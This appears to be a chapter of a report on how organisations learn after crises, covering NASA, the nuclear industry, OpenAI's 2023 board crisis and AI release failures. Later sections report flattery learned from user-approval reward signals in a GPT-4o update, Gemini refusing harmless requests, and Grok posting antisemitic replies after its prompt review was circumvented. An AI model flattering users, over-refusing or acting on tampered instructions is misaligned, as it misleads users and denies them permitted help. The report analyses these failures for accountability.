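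Staff turnover is one plausible reason for forgetting. Madsen noted that 37 percent of mining employees leave each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, about 40 percent of those present for a fatal accident would remain after two years and 10 percent after five. The mines' improvement disappeared over roughly the same period. However, new hires tend to leave sooner than veterans, so the share of witnesses who stayed was probably higher. Haunschild and colleagues add complacency, new executives, pressure from investors and reorganization, so reorganizing to fix problems may also contribute to forgetting.

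### From *Challenger* to *Columbia*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to a faulty joint in a booster rocket. It also found that warnings had not reached the managers who decided on the launch, that schedules were too tight, and that NASA's safety staff had been "silent".

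NASA spent 32 months redesigning the joint before it flew again. It also moved control of the shuttle program to its headquarters in Washington and created a safety office there. But when *Columbia* was lost in 2003, investigators found that three problems had returned: schedule pressure, a silent safety program, and the habit of accepting unexpected damage, which Vaughan had described as the normalization of deviance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concluded that management had undone the changes over time.

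One important change was incomplete from the start. The Rogers Commission wanted the new office to have direct authority over safety throughout NASA, but the agency created it without that authority. Each space center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director.

In the decade before *Columbia*, the shuttle program's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power, and NASA cut its safety staff and handed much of the oversight to contractors. The Board found one person holding at least three safety positions. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld's *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* describes a longer decline in the safety program NASA set up after the Apollo fire. The program kept its name, but most of its important functions disappeared or went to contractors.

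The reforms may also have made people too confident. The Board thought that making so many changes encouraged NASA to believe the system was safe. The 87 missions the shuttle then flew without another loss had the same effect. But a shuttle with a 1-in-100 chance of disaster on each flight would still have a 42 percent chance of completing 87 flights safely.

The shuttle may still have become safer. NASA lost one of the first 25 flights and one of the next 88. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 25, the chance of losing at most one of those 88 would have been only about 13 percent. In September 2001 a NASA official testified that the agency had reduced the risk by more than a factor of five, but two accidents are far too few to confirm that figure.

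Hindsight bias may have led the Board to see too many similarities to *Challenger*, but some of its best evidence was on record before the second accident. This evidence included the budget cuts and a 1999 warning from an independent team that the shuttle was not an "operational" vehicle in the usual sense.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams to inspect nuclear plants and grade them against standards that often exceed legal requirements. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities, so people who run one plant regularly see how others are run.

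INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) puts its annual budget at $81.6 million, mostly from members' dues, and its staff at about 360, including some on loan from the industry. Every company operating a commercial nuclear plant in the country had always been a member. If a member ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company, which would make it harder for the plant to get insurance, though INPO had never needed to do so.

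In the early 1980s, the typical nuclear plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most plants had none of these shutdowns. Workers' radiation exposure and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

INPO supplied these figures, and its work isn't the only possible explanation for them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was inspecting the same plants, and after 28 years their operators had much more routine experience. Outsiders also can't easily check how much INPO contributed, because it keeps its evaluation of each plant confidential. But INPO's inspections have clearly lasted.

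### What made the difference

NASA could deny its safety office the authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended, and no outside body made it reconsider. Nuclear utilities had more to lose by ignoring the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because the industry's collectively owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reviews INPO's evaluations for problems that might make a plant uninsurable.

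INPO and NASA's safety staff were also funded differently. INPO's dues depend on how many plants and reactors a member has, so one company's bad year has little effect on INPO's budget. NASA's safety staff had to compete with the rest of the agency for money. Utility executives could still weaken INPO's financial protection, because they control its board and approve the dues, but they would have to agree to do so.

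Nuclear plant operators had a strong reason to inspect one another, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The commentator Devanney argues that they also had a more direct financial tie, because the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, had in effect made them each other's insurers, and that Three Mile Island made them realize this. NASA ran the only American shuttles, so it had no peers with a similar stake in inspecting it.

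Safety was also more profitable in the nuclear industry. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Preventing one saves a utility money, whereas at NASA a safety measure often meant a later launch. At the coal mines, safety also seemed to come at the expense of productivity, which fell 11 percent. Two histories aren't enough to determine which of these differences mattered most, and INPO is a well-known example partly because it survived.

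It is not yet clear how many new reactor companies will join the arrangement. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, thought it too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing how the regulator would treat very small reactors. Another pilot company, Oklo, hoped to join the supplier program as early as 2026, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. Most of the companies hoping to build reactors have never built one, so they have not yet had the savings from fewer shutdowns that make INPO attractive to utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also plans fewer plant inspections, which its chair justifies partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The arrival of new companies and the reduction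 in inspections would both leave more to voluntary cooperation.

### Four questions about a change

These histories suggest four questions to ask about any change an organization makes after a crisis, including the changes at AI developers:

1. Did someone write a rule?
2. Did the rule get staff and money?
3. Did people follow it when that was costly?
4. Did it work in the next comparable event?

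A written rule should state who must act and who may overrule them. Anyone who checked only whether NASA's safety office existed would have judged it a success. Staff and money need checking more than once, because the cuts at NASA came years after the reform. For INPO, the comparable check is whether it still has enough inspectors and money to visit every plant.

Following a rule is stronger evidence of commitment when it delays a launch or forces a plant to shut down than when it is easy. NASA's record was mixed. Between the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, it grounded the shuttles three times for a month or more because of technical problems. But after the foam strike on *Atlantis*, managers first allowed another launch before the deadline for corrective action, then postponed the deadline again until after *Columbia*'s flight.

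Whether a reform held up depends on which later events count as comparable to the first. No shuttle was lost to a booster joint failure after NASA redesigned the joint following *Challenger*, so the reform worked if only joint failures count. But the Rogers Commission had also found that warnings did not reach the people who could act on them. The foam strike on *Columbia* had a different trigger but tested that same weakness, and NASA's reform failed. INPO has not faced as severe a test, because no American plant has had another accident like Three Mile Island. Its inspections may have prevented one, but they could also have weaknesses that have gone unexposed for decades.

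## Who held authority at OpenAI in the board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed its president, Greg Brockman, from the board. More than 700 employees, nearly the entire staff, then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest financial backer, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. By November 21 the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

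The directors' power came from OpenAI's unusual structure. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, which signed the contracts with Microsoft. The nonprofit's board remained in charge of both. It had a duty to the mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and it could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. According to Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony, Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors".

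She gave that testimony in a lawsuit that has produced much of the public evidence about the crisis. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started the rival company xAI, sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and others of betraying the nonprofit's mission. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, former directors and executives testified about what had led to the dismissal. The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury did not rule on the merits, and the judge dismissed the claims as untimely. The verdict therefore does not settle who was telling the truth about 2023. Musk has said he will appeal.

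### Legal power and practical power

The board had the legal power to fire Altman. WilmerHale, a law firm that the reconstituted board hired to review the episode, found that the earlier directors had acted within their "broad discretion", according to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024. But the directors could not run the company without its staff, and Microsoft was ready to hire every employee. The 700 employees who threatened to quit were therefore risking much less than one employee making the same threat alone. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had wanted Altman and Brockman to join Microsoft instead of starting a competitor. Field and Lopatto (2026) quote him as wanting to "hang onto the band" that had built the technology.

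Many of them also had money at stake. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* notes that the dismissal coincided with a tender offer, in which employees could sell some of their shares to investors. By 2026 Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, had a stake worth more than $50 million. The employees' letter therefore can't show how many trusted Altman and how many wanted to protect their savings or their employer.

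Two people close to the dismissal had mixed views, and their reasons for supporting Altman did not depend on believing that he had behaved well. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, voted to remove Altman and then signed a letter supporting his return. He said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had serious complaints about Altman but wanted him to stay because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

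The gap between legal and practical power was at least partly a latent weakness. An inspector with full access in 2022 could have read the bylaws and the Microsoft contracts and asked who would do the work if the chief executive left and took the staff with him. The scale of the revolt would have been harder to predict, and the directors may have made it larger by explaining so little. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification, and fewer people might have signed the letter if they had given one, though we can't tell how many fewer from a single crisis.

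The bylaws were a poor guide to who could decide whether Altman stayed. Whether that was a weakness depends on whether the directors were right to fire him. If they were, the staff and Microsoft defeated the one body whose job was to put the mission first. If they were wrong, the staff's leverage worked as a safeguard against a bad decision.

### What the directors knew

Helen Toner, another of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* quotes her as saying she was "used to" the board not being informed. This resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

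Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time of the launch, described a stronger reaction, testifying that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication with them. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her account needs more support than Toner's. But both women described management leaving the board out, and McCauley testified to the same failure.

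McCauley said this mattered because the board oversaw the for-profit company mainly by relying on what management told it. She said the directors had little confidence that this information was good enough for informed decisions. She also accused Altman of lying to another director by saying that she, McCauley, wanted Toner off the board. Toner had published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. Directors could check a claim like that by talking to each other, but they could not check most of what Altman told them about the company that way.

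Altman denied any intent to deceive. KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom reports that he said he felt bad about "misunderstandings" with the board and acknowledged a "breakdown of trust". His honesty remains in dispute, but the board had a structural problem either way, because it depended on the chief executive for the information it needed to judge him. Such a board can lack important facts if the chief executive lies, or if he is busy and forgets to mention them.

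David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk's side that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that the board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from the chief executive. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he assumed that the facts they gave him were true. Still, few people would defend the opposite standard, and a board that met Schizer's would have demanded better information long before November 2023.

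### Complaints that went around the chief executive

Altman's colleagues complained about him privately. Sutskever had considered removing him for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". Toner said the board's decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns.

The directors then asked Sutskever for evidence. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says the request came either from Adam D'Angelo or from D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley together. He responded with a 52-page document that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Elsewhere in the transcript, Sutskever says he kept the document secret from Altman because he feared Altman would find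 a way to make the discussions "disappear".

This escalation reached people who could act on the complaints, but it took about a year and worked partly because the person collecting them happened to sit on the board. An engineer with the same concerns might not have known which director to approach, or whether that director would tell Altman.

Secrecy also made the evidence harder to check. The directors could not ask many people about Altman without risking that he would find out. WilmerHale found that they acted without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns. A formal investigation would have let them question witnesses openly, but it would also have given Altman time to organize his defense.

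Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman, yet she didn't want the board to dismiss him. A file of screenshots could show her complaints about his management without showing whether she thought he should keep his job, and the directors needed to know both before they acted. They made her interim chief executive on the day they dismissed him.

Sutskever wrote the document before the dismissal, so it is less open to hindsight bias than what the witnesses said in 2026. It shows that senior people had these concerns before they knew how the crisis would end. But he wrote it to support a case and took most of his material from one colleague, so it does not prove that every accusation in it was true.

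### No plan for the weekend

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, had given key stakeholders no advance notice, and had thought the dismissal would ease the company's management problems without destabilizing it. Within three days they had replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. McCauley testified that directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman had been phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

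The directors' plan relied on Murati, but they had not secured her support, much as the Cerro Grande burn plan relied on backup crews that no one had secured.

The directors acted quickly and in secret because, if they had consulted Microsoft or the senior staff, Altman would probably have found out and could have rallied support before the vote. But without involving outsiders, they could still have written a fuller explanation for employees, agreed on what to do if many employees threatened to quit, and chosen a successor willing to defend the decision. It is hard to know whether this would have been enough. Preparing well might also have led the directors to conclude that they could not win, and so not to try.

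### Four accounts of the same dismissal

According to the published summary of the WilmerHale review, the board dismissed Altman because of a "breakdown in trust" between them, not because the directors thought its products were unsafe or insecure, that it was moving too fast, that its finances were in trouble, or that it had misled investors, customers or partners. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

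Toner and McCauley put more of the responsibility on Altman. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley said his behavior caused repeated crises, and she described a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty.

Murati's complaint was mainly about management. She said Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, which set executives against each other and undermined her in her job. Khaleej Times reports that she said he was "creating chaos". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that she said this about Musk, which is probably a mistake, since Musk had left the board five years before the crisis. Altman accepted that trust had broken down and that he and the board had "a big difference of opinion", but not that he had lied.

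These accounts all agree that the board stopped trusting Altman, but they differ on whether that distrust was justified. The WilmerHale summary largely avoids that question. It accepts that the board gave its actual reasons in its public statement on the day of the dismissal, which said Altman was "not consistently candid" with the board.

McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". This is compatible with the WilmerHale finding if the directors had no particular dangerous product in mind but worried that they might not hear of one. Given her testimony, the summary does not establish that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal.

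All the witnesses had something at stake. Altman was defending his job, because Musk wanted the court to remove him. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the crisis, and Murati and Sutskever had since founded their own AI companies. The points on which they agree are more valuable because their interests differed. Four of them said that Altman had been dishonest with colleagues or directors, including Murati, who had wanted him to stay.

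### What OpenAI published of the review

WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the earlier board. The *Columbia* accident investigators reviewed about as many documents and published a detailed report. OpenAI published a summary of a few hundred words, without quoting any documents or naming any witnesses.

It is unclear whether a full written report exists. PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, says OpenAI "has not made the report public", which implies that one exists. But OpenAI's own announcement mentions only findings, a summary, and several briefings that WilmerHale gave to a special committee of the board. When Musk's lawyers asked the judge to keep the review out of the trial, they attached the board's draft resolutions, the press release, some emails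 about media coverage and a social media post by Murati, but no report. This is weak evidence that none exists, since Musk may not have had access to one.

The judge kept nearly all of this from the jury. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the episode, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. Allowing testimony about the investigation, she wrote, would require a "mini-trial" on the investigation itself. She was ruling on what would be fair to put before a jury, so the order does not imply that the review was poor.

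The review's independence is also hard to judge. A committee of the new board hired WilmerHale on December 8, more than two weeks after Altman's return. A finding that the board should have kept him out would have been very awkward for that client. But D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, was still a director in March 2024, when the board unanimously backed Altman. D'Angelo may have found the evidence persuasive or accepted that the matter was over.

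### What changed, and what it addressed

OpenAI announced most of its governance changes along with the summary in March 2024. The reporters Tong and Tiwary noted at the time that the board gave few details. Later that year, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee, and in October 2025 it completed a restructuring that required long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The table matches each change to the weakness it could plausibly reduce.

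| Change | Weakness from November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Corporate governance guidelines | Possibly the board's lack of information, though the announcement doesn't describe their content |
| Stronger conflict-of-interest policy | Directors' doubts about what Altman disclosed |
| Anonymous whistleblower hotline | Complaints that reached directors only privately |
| New board committees, including one on mission and strategy | None directly |
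| Three new directors in March 2024 | The board's lack of preparation for a crisis |
| Safety and Security Committee | Directors' lack of information about new products |
| Restructuring of 2025, with conditions from the states | The nonprofit's authority on paper, but not its dependence on staff and investors |

The hotline is the closest match, since an employee or contractor can now report a concern without knowing a director. It would have been less useful to Sutskever and Murati, because 52 pages of screenshots from executives' conversations would have identified their source almost at once. A hotline also doesn't settle who investigates a complaint about the chief executive or how they do it.

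The conflict policy addresses a concern from McCauley's testimony, that Altman had not disclosed potential conflicts of interest to the board. He has invested in many companies, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists three that do business with OpenAI: the payments firm Stripe, the chip company Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, whose board he chaired until recently. A policy can allow such dealings if he discloses his stake and stays out of the decision. Outsiders can't tell whether he did so without seeing the policy or a record of how the board applied it.

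The new directors were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel; and Fidji Simo, then head of the delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board with them. The three new directors had much more experience running large organizations than their predecessors, which should help in a sudden crisis. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the departing directors' replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI partly made up for this in August 2024 by appointing Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University.

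Kolter went on to chair the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI had set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member, then made it independent of management that September and gave it the power to delay model releases. This is probably the most important reorganization on the list, because it changed who must be told about a release and who may stop it. Oddly, it addresses product safety, which WilmerHale had found was not behind the dismissal. The committee makes more sense as an answer to Toner's complaint about ChatGPT, though OpenAI has not presented it that way.

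The restructuring turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation kept control, including the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. California set out its conditions in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware said in a letter that it did not object. One condition required the Foundation to add, within a year, another director who was not on the company's board.

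*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, says the Foundation met that condition but not its intent. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. His appointment brought the number of directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board to two out of eleven. The other nine must look after both the mission and the investors' company, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). This overlap makes the Foundation less likely to challenge the company when their interests diverge. It can also help, because directors who sit on both boards hear more about the company than outsiders would, and the old board had suffered from hearing too little.

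None of these changes makes the board less dependent on the people it oversees. The company is much larger now, with a valuation of $852 billion in May 2026 and plans to sell shares to the public. Employees with valuable shares have at least as much reason to resist a sudden dismissal as they had in 2023. The states' involvement could help a future board, since employees can't threaten an attorney general with a mass resignation. But a state's power to enforce the terms of a charity may still be of little use to directors who need engineers to keep working.

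### How well the changes have held

Of the four questions about lasting change, the one about a written rule has the clearest answer. California's condition on directors set a number and a deadline, so anyone could check whether it was met. The governance guidelines and the conflict policy also count as rules, but their announcement committed OpenAI to nothing an outsider could check.

The evidence on staff and money is mixed. Kolter testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that he had not seen the company put profit ahead of it. As a director, he was partly describing his own work. Campbell testified that OpenAI had dissolved her team, which prepared for the risks of very advanced AI, and another that worked on keeping such systems under human control. Members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she didn't see any that would let her do the same work. Neither gave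 a figure for the Safety and Security Committee's own resources.

There is less evidence about whether people follow the new rules when doing so requires a sacrifice. Appointing Christiano met a legal obligation and required little sacrifice from the company. A serious complaint about a senior executive would test the hotline, but none is publicly known. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", a charge they dispute, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The committee at least gave them a formal place to send a complaint, which Sutskever did not have in 2023.

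The board has not since faced another serious dispute with a chief executive whom most of the staff support. Musk's lawsuit threatened Altman's position, but it came from outside the company, and the board supported Altman. The Foundation's control of OpenAI will remain untested until the directors again want something that the chief executive, the staff and the investors all oppose.

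## How AI developers decide to release a model, as rushed launches showed

OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media, so others at the company had decided it was ready. AI developers make such decisions often, because they release updates as well as new models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year.

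When a launch goes wrong, the fault in the product is different from the weakness in the release process that let it through. If a company releases a chatbot that flatters people because it has no test for flattery, or because it overruled its testers to meet a launch date, restoring the old version removes the fault but not the weakness. Later launches are therefore better evidence that the company has learned than a quick withdrawal is.

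### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. According to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, the company's leaders had set the date, and some of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests to meet it. OpenAI had designed these tests to catch catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to use them. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and testers fit them into a single week.

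OpenAI prepared more carefully than the party suggests. A member of the team responsible for the tests said he had agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs and booked evaluators in several cities. He thought a week had been enough, and a spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

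The fallback was a safeguard because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed. But it depended on someone recognizing an alarming result. That job fell partly to the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews a scorecard of risks and advises the company's leaders. The team had warned the group that it would have limited time.

Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass the tests, and the Post described no dangerous ability that the tests missed. The launch was something like a near miss, because the process had a weakness but the model had no known fault of the kind the tests were meant to catch. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, but the promise, as reported, didn't specify how many days, so an outsider could not have checked at the next launch whether OpenAI had kept it.

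### The update that flattered users

A year later, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had done well in most of its tests. The company began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honesty or good sense. It validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it also endorsed harmful ideas. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

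OpenAI published two posts about the faulty model. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. That explains the fault in the model but not the decision to release it. The programmer Simon Willison called this post "relatively thin" but later welcomed the second, longer one in a blog entry, comparing it to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

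The second post describes how the fault arose. In one stage of training, the model writes answers that are scored on several *reward signals*, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which can favor agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

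OpenAI's sycophantic model update resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents, in which each part passes inspection and only the combination is dangerous, except that OpenAI also tested the combination. Automated tests of the model's behavior looked good, as did an *A/B test*, in which OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and usage. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered deliberate misuse. Only expert testers who had spent time talking to the model raised doubts. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

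None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and researchers at the company were studying related problems. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it had an entire section on the subject. The gap was a latent weakness because anyone could have found it in March by comparing the Spec with the list of tests.

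OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and uneasy experts, and it went with the numbers. It later said this was "the wrong call".

The numbers were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because thumbs-up data had helped train the update and was also one of the measures OpenAI looked at in A/B tests. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, so the test and the fault shared a cause, as with the backup systems discussed earlier.

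A larger A/B test would not have solved this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the update encourages one user in 5,000 to do something dangerous, and that the test includes 20,000 people. About four of them would be affected, and they may well click thumbs-up. Their ratings would barely change the average, which would show that people like the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate would affect about 100,000 people a week after release. To find the problem among the 20,000, someone would have to read the conversations or test directly for sycophancy.

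The experts' unease may look more decisive in hindsight than it was. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how often testers had expressed the same unease about updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI's posts don't include that information.

Neither post mentions a deadline, so more time, the remedy for the 2024 launch, might not have helped here. The update needed a test for sycophancy, or testers who could block its release. OpenAI promised to add the test and to block launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. This changes *decision rights*, the settled rules on who may stop, approve or restart an activity, but the change is incomplete because OpenAI did not say who would weigh the evidence or how much concern would be enough to block a launch.

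### Google's pictures of people

Google had been under pressure since late 2022, when it responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red" (Fortune, 2026). In early February 2024, it added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Three weeks later, it stopped the generator from making pictures of people. Some pictures had been historically absurd, such as Black soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and Gemini had refused some harmless requests.

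Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the public explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range would be wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended. Both are faults in the product, and Raghavan did not say whether anyone had tried historical requests before the launch or who had approved it.

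Haste may partly explain the problems with Gemini's pictures. They came from a separate, older model that Google had "tacked onto" Gemini to get the feature out faster, according to a report from The Verge reproduced by Techyes (2024). The report also described poor alignment between the researchers who built Google's models and the group that put them into products.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo, part of which 9to5Google published, that the company would make structural changes, improve its launch processes and do more *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a product fail. The Decoder's *Google boss Pichai calls history-distorting AI images "completely unacceptable"* reported that the generator would return in a few weeks, but pictures of people did not come back until late August, and then only for paying users at first. The six-month delay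 suggests that Google meant its promise of "extensive testing" before turning them on again, although the fault may also have been hard to fix.

The wider changes are harder to interpret. In *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees that April, Pichai wrote that Google was standardizing launch requirements for AI features and investing more in red-teaming. Google also moved some of the teams responsible for safe use of AI closer to the people building the models, and others into its central Trust and Safety group. This reorganization changed who worked with whom before a launch, but Google presented the changes as a way to "improve velocity and execution". In October 2024, Pichai moved the Gemini product group into Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, partly to speed up deployment.

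Meyer found that crises give managers a chance to make changes unrelated to the crisis, and Google's managers may have taken that chance. An anonymous engineer told Fortune in 2026 that when something isn't working, Google generally responds with "a huge reorg". The standard launch requirements are the change most likely to prevent another embarrassing release, but Pichai didn't explain in his note what they were or who could block the release of a product that failed to meet them.

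### Grok as a repeated test

xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network, X, so many of its failures are public too. In February 2025, users found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, explained that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the company had removed it as soon as people pointed it out, according to Fortune (2025). Removing the line was local repair.

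In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after somebody again changed its prompt. This time xAI had a review process for such changes, but it admitted in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that the process had been "circumvented".

In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced the posts to an update in another part of its software, which had added old, discarded instructions to the prompt. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI stressed that the underlying language model was not to blame, so the fault probably lay in its release process. The company said it tests changes before releasing them, but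 did not say whether it had tested this one.

xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after it disabled the bot. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI sets AI benchmark records* (2025) describes the launch as the end of a turbulent week. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok 4 came without the safety report that leading developers usually publish, though xAI said it had run internal tests. US lawmakers sent the company questions, including what testing it completed before updates to Grok went public, in the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

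The most harmful failure came from a planned feature. In late December 2025, xAI added a picture-editing button to Grok, and people used it on a mass scale to undress women and children in photographs (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). X first put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On January 9, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still offered it to everyone, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Broader restrictions followed on January 14.

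The table compares what the company promised with what happened next.

| Promise | What happened next |
|---|---|
| May 2025: no employee will be able to change the prompt without review | In July, an update elsewhere in the software changed the instructions |
| May 2025: a team will watch for bad answers around the clock | In July, the faulty update stayed live for 16 hours |
| July 2025: more checks before release | In December, the picture-editing button went out without adequate safeguards |
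| January 2026: Grok on X will no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing | The next morning, people in three European countries could reportedly still generate such pictures |

The last row relies on the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), which cited reports from the UK, France and Belgium. Nine months later, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters for findings that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users said those people had not consented. The article doesn't date the findings, so they may be from early in the year.

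In each of the February, May and July incidents, a change to Grok's instructions reached the public without an effective check. The May repair was too narrow because it covered employees who edited the prompt but not software that could add to it. Publishing the prompt, another promise from May, would not help readers if other code inserted instructions missing from the published version.

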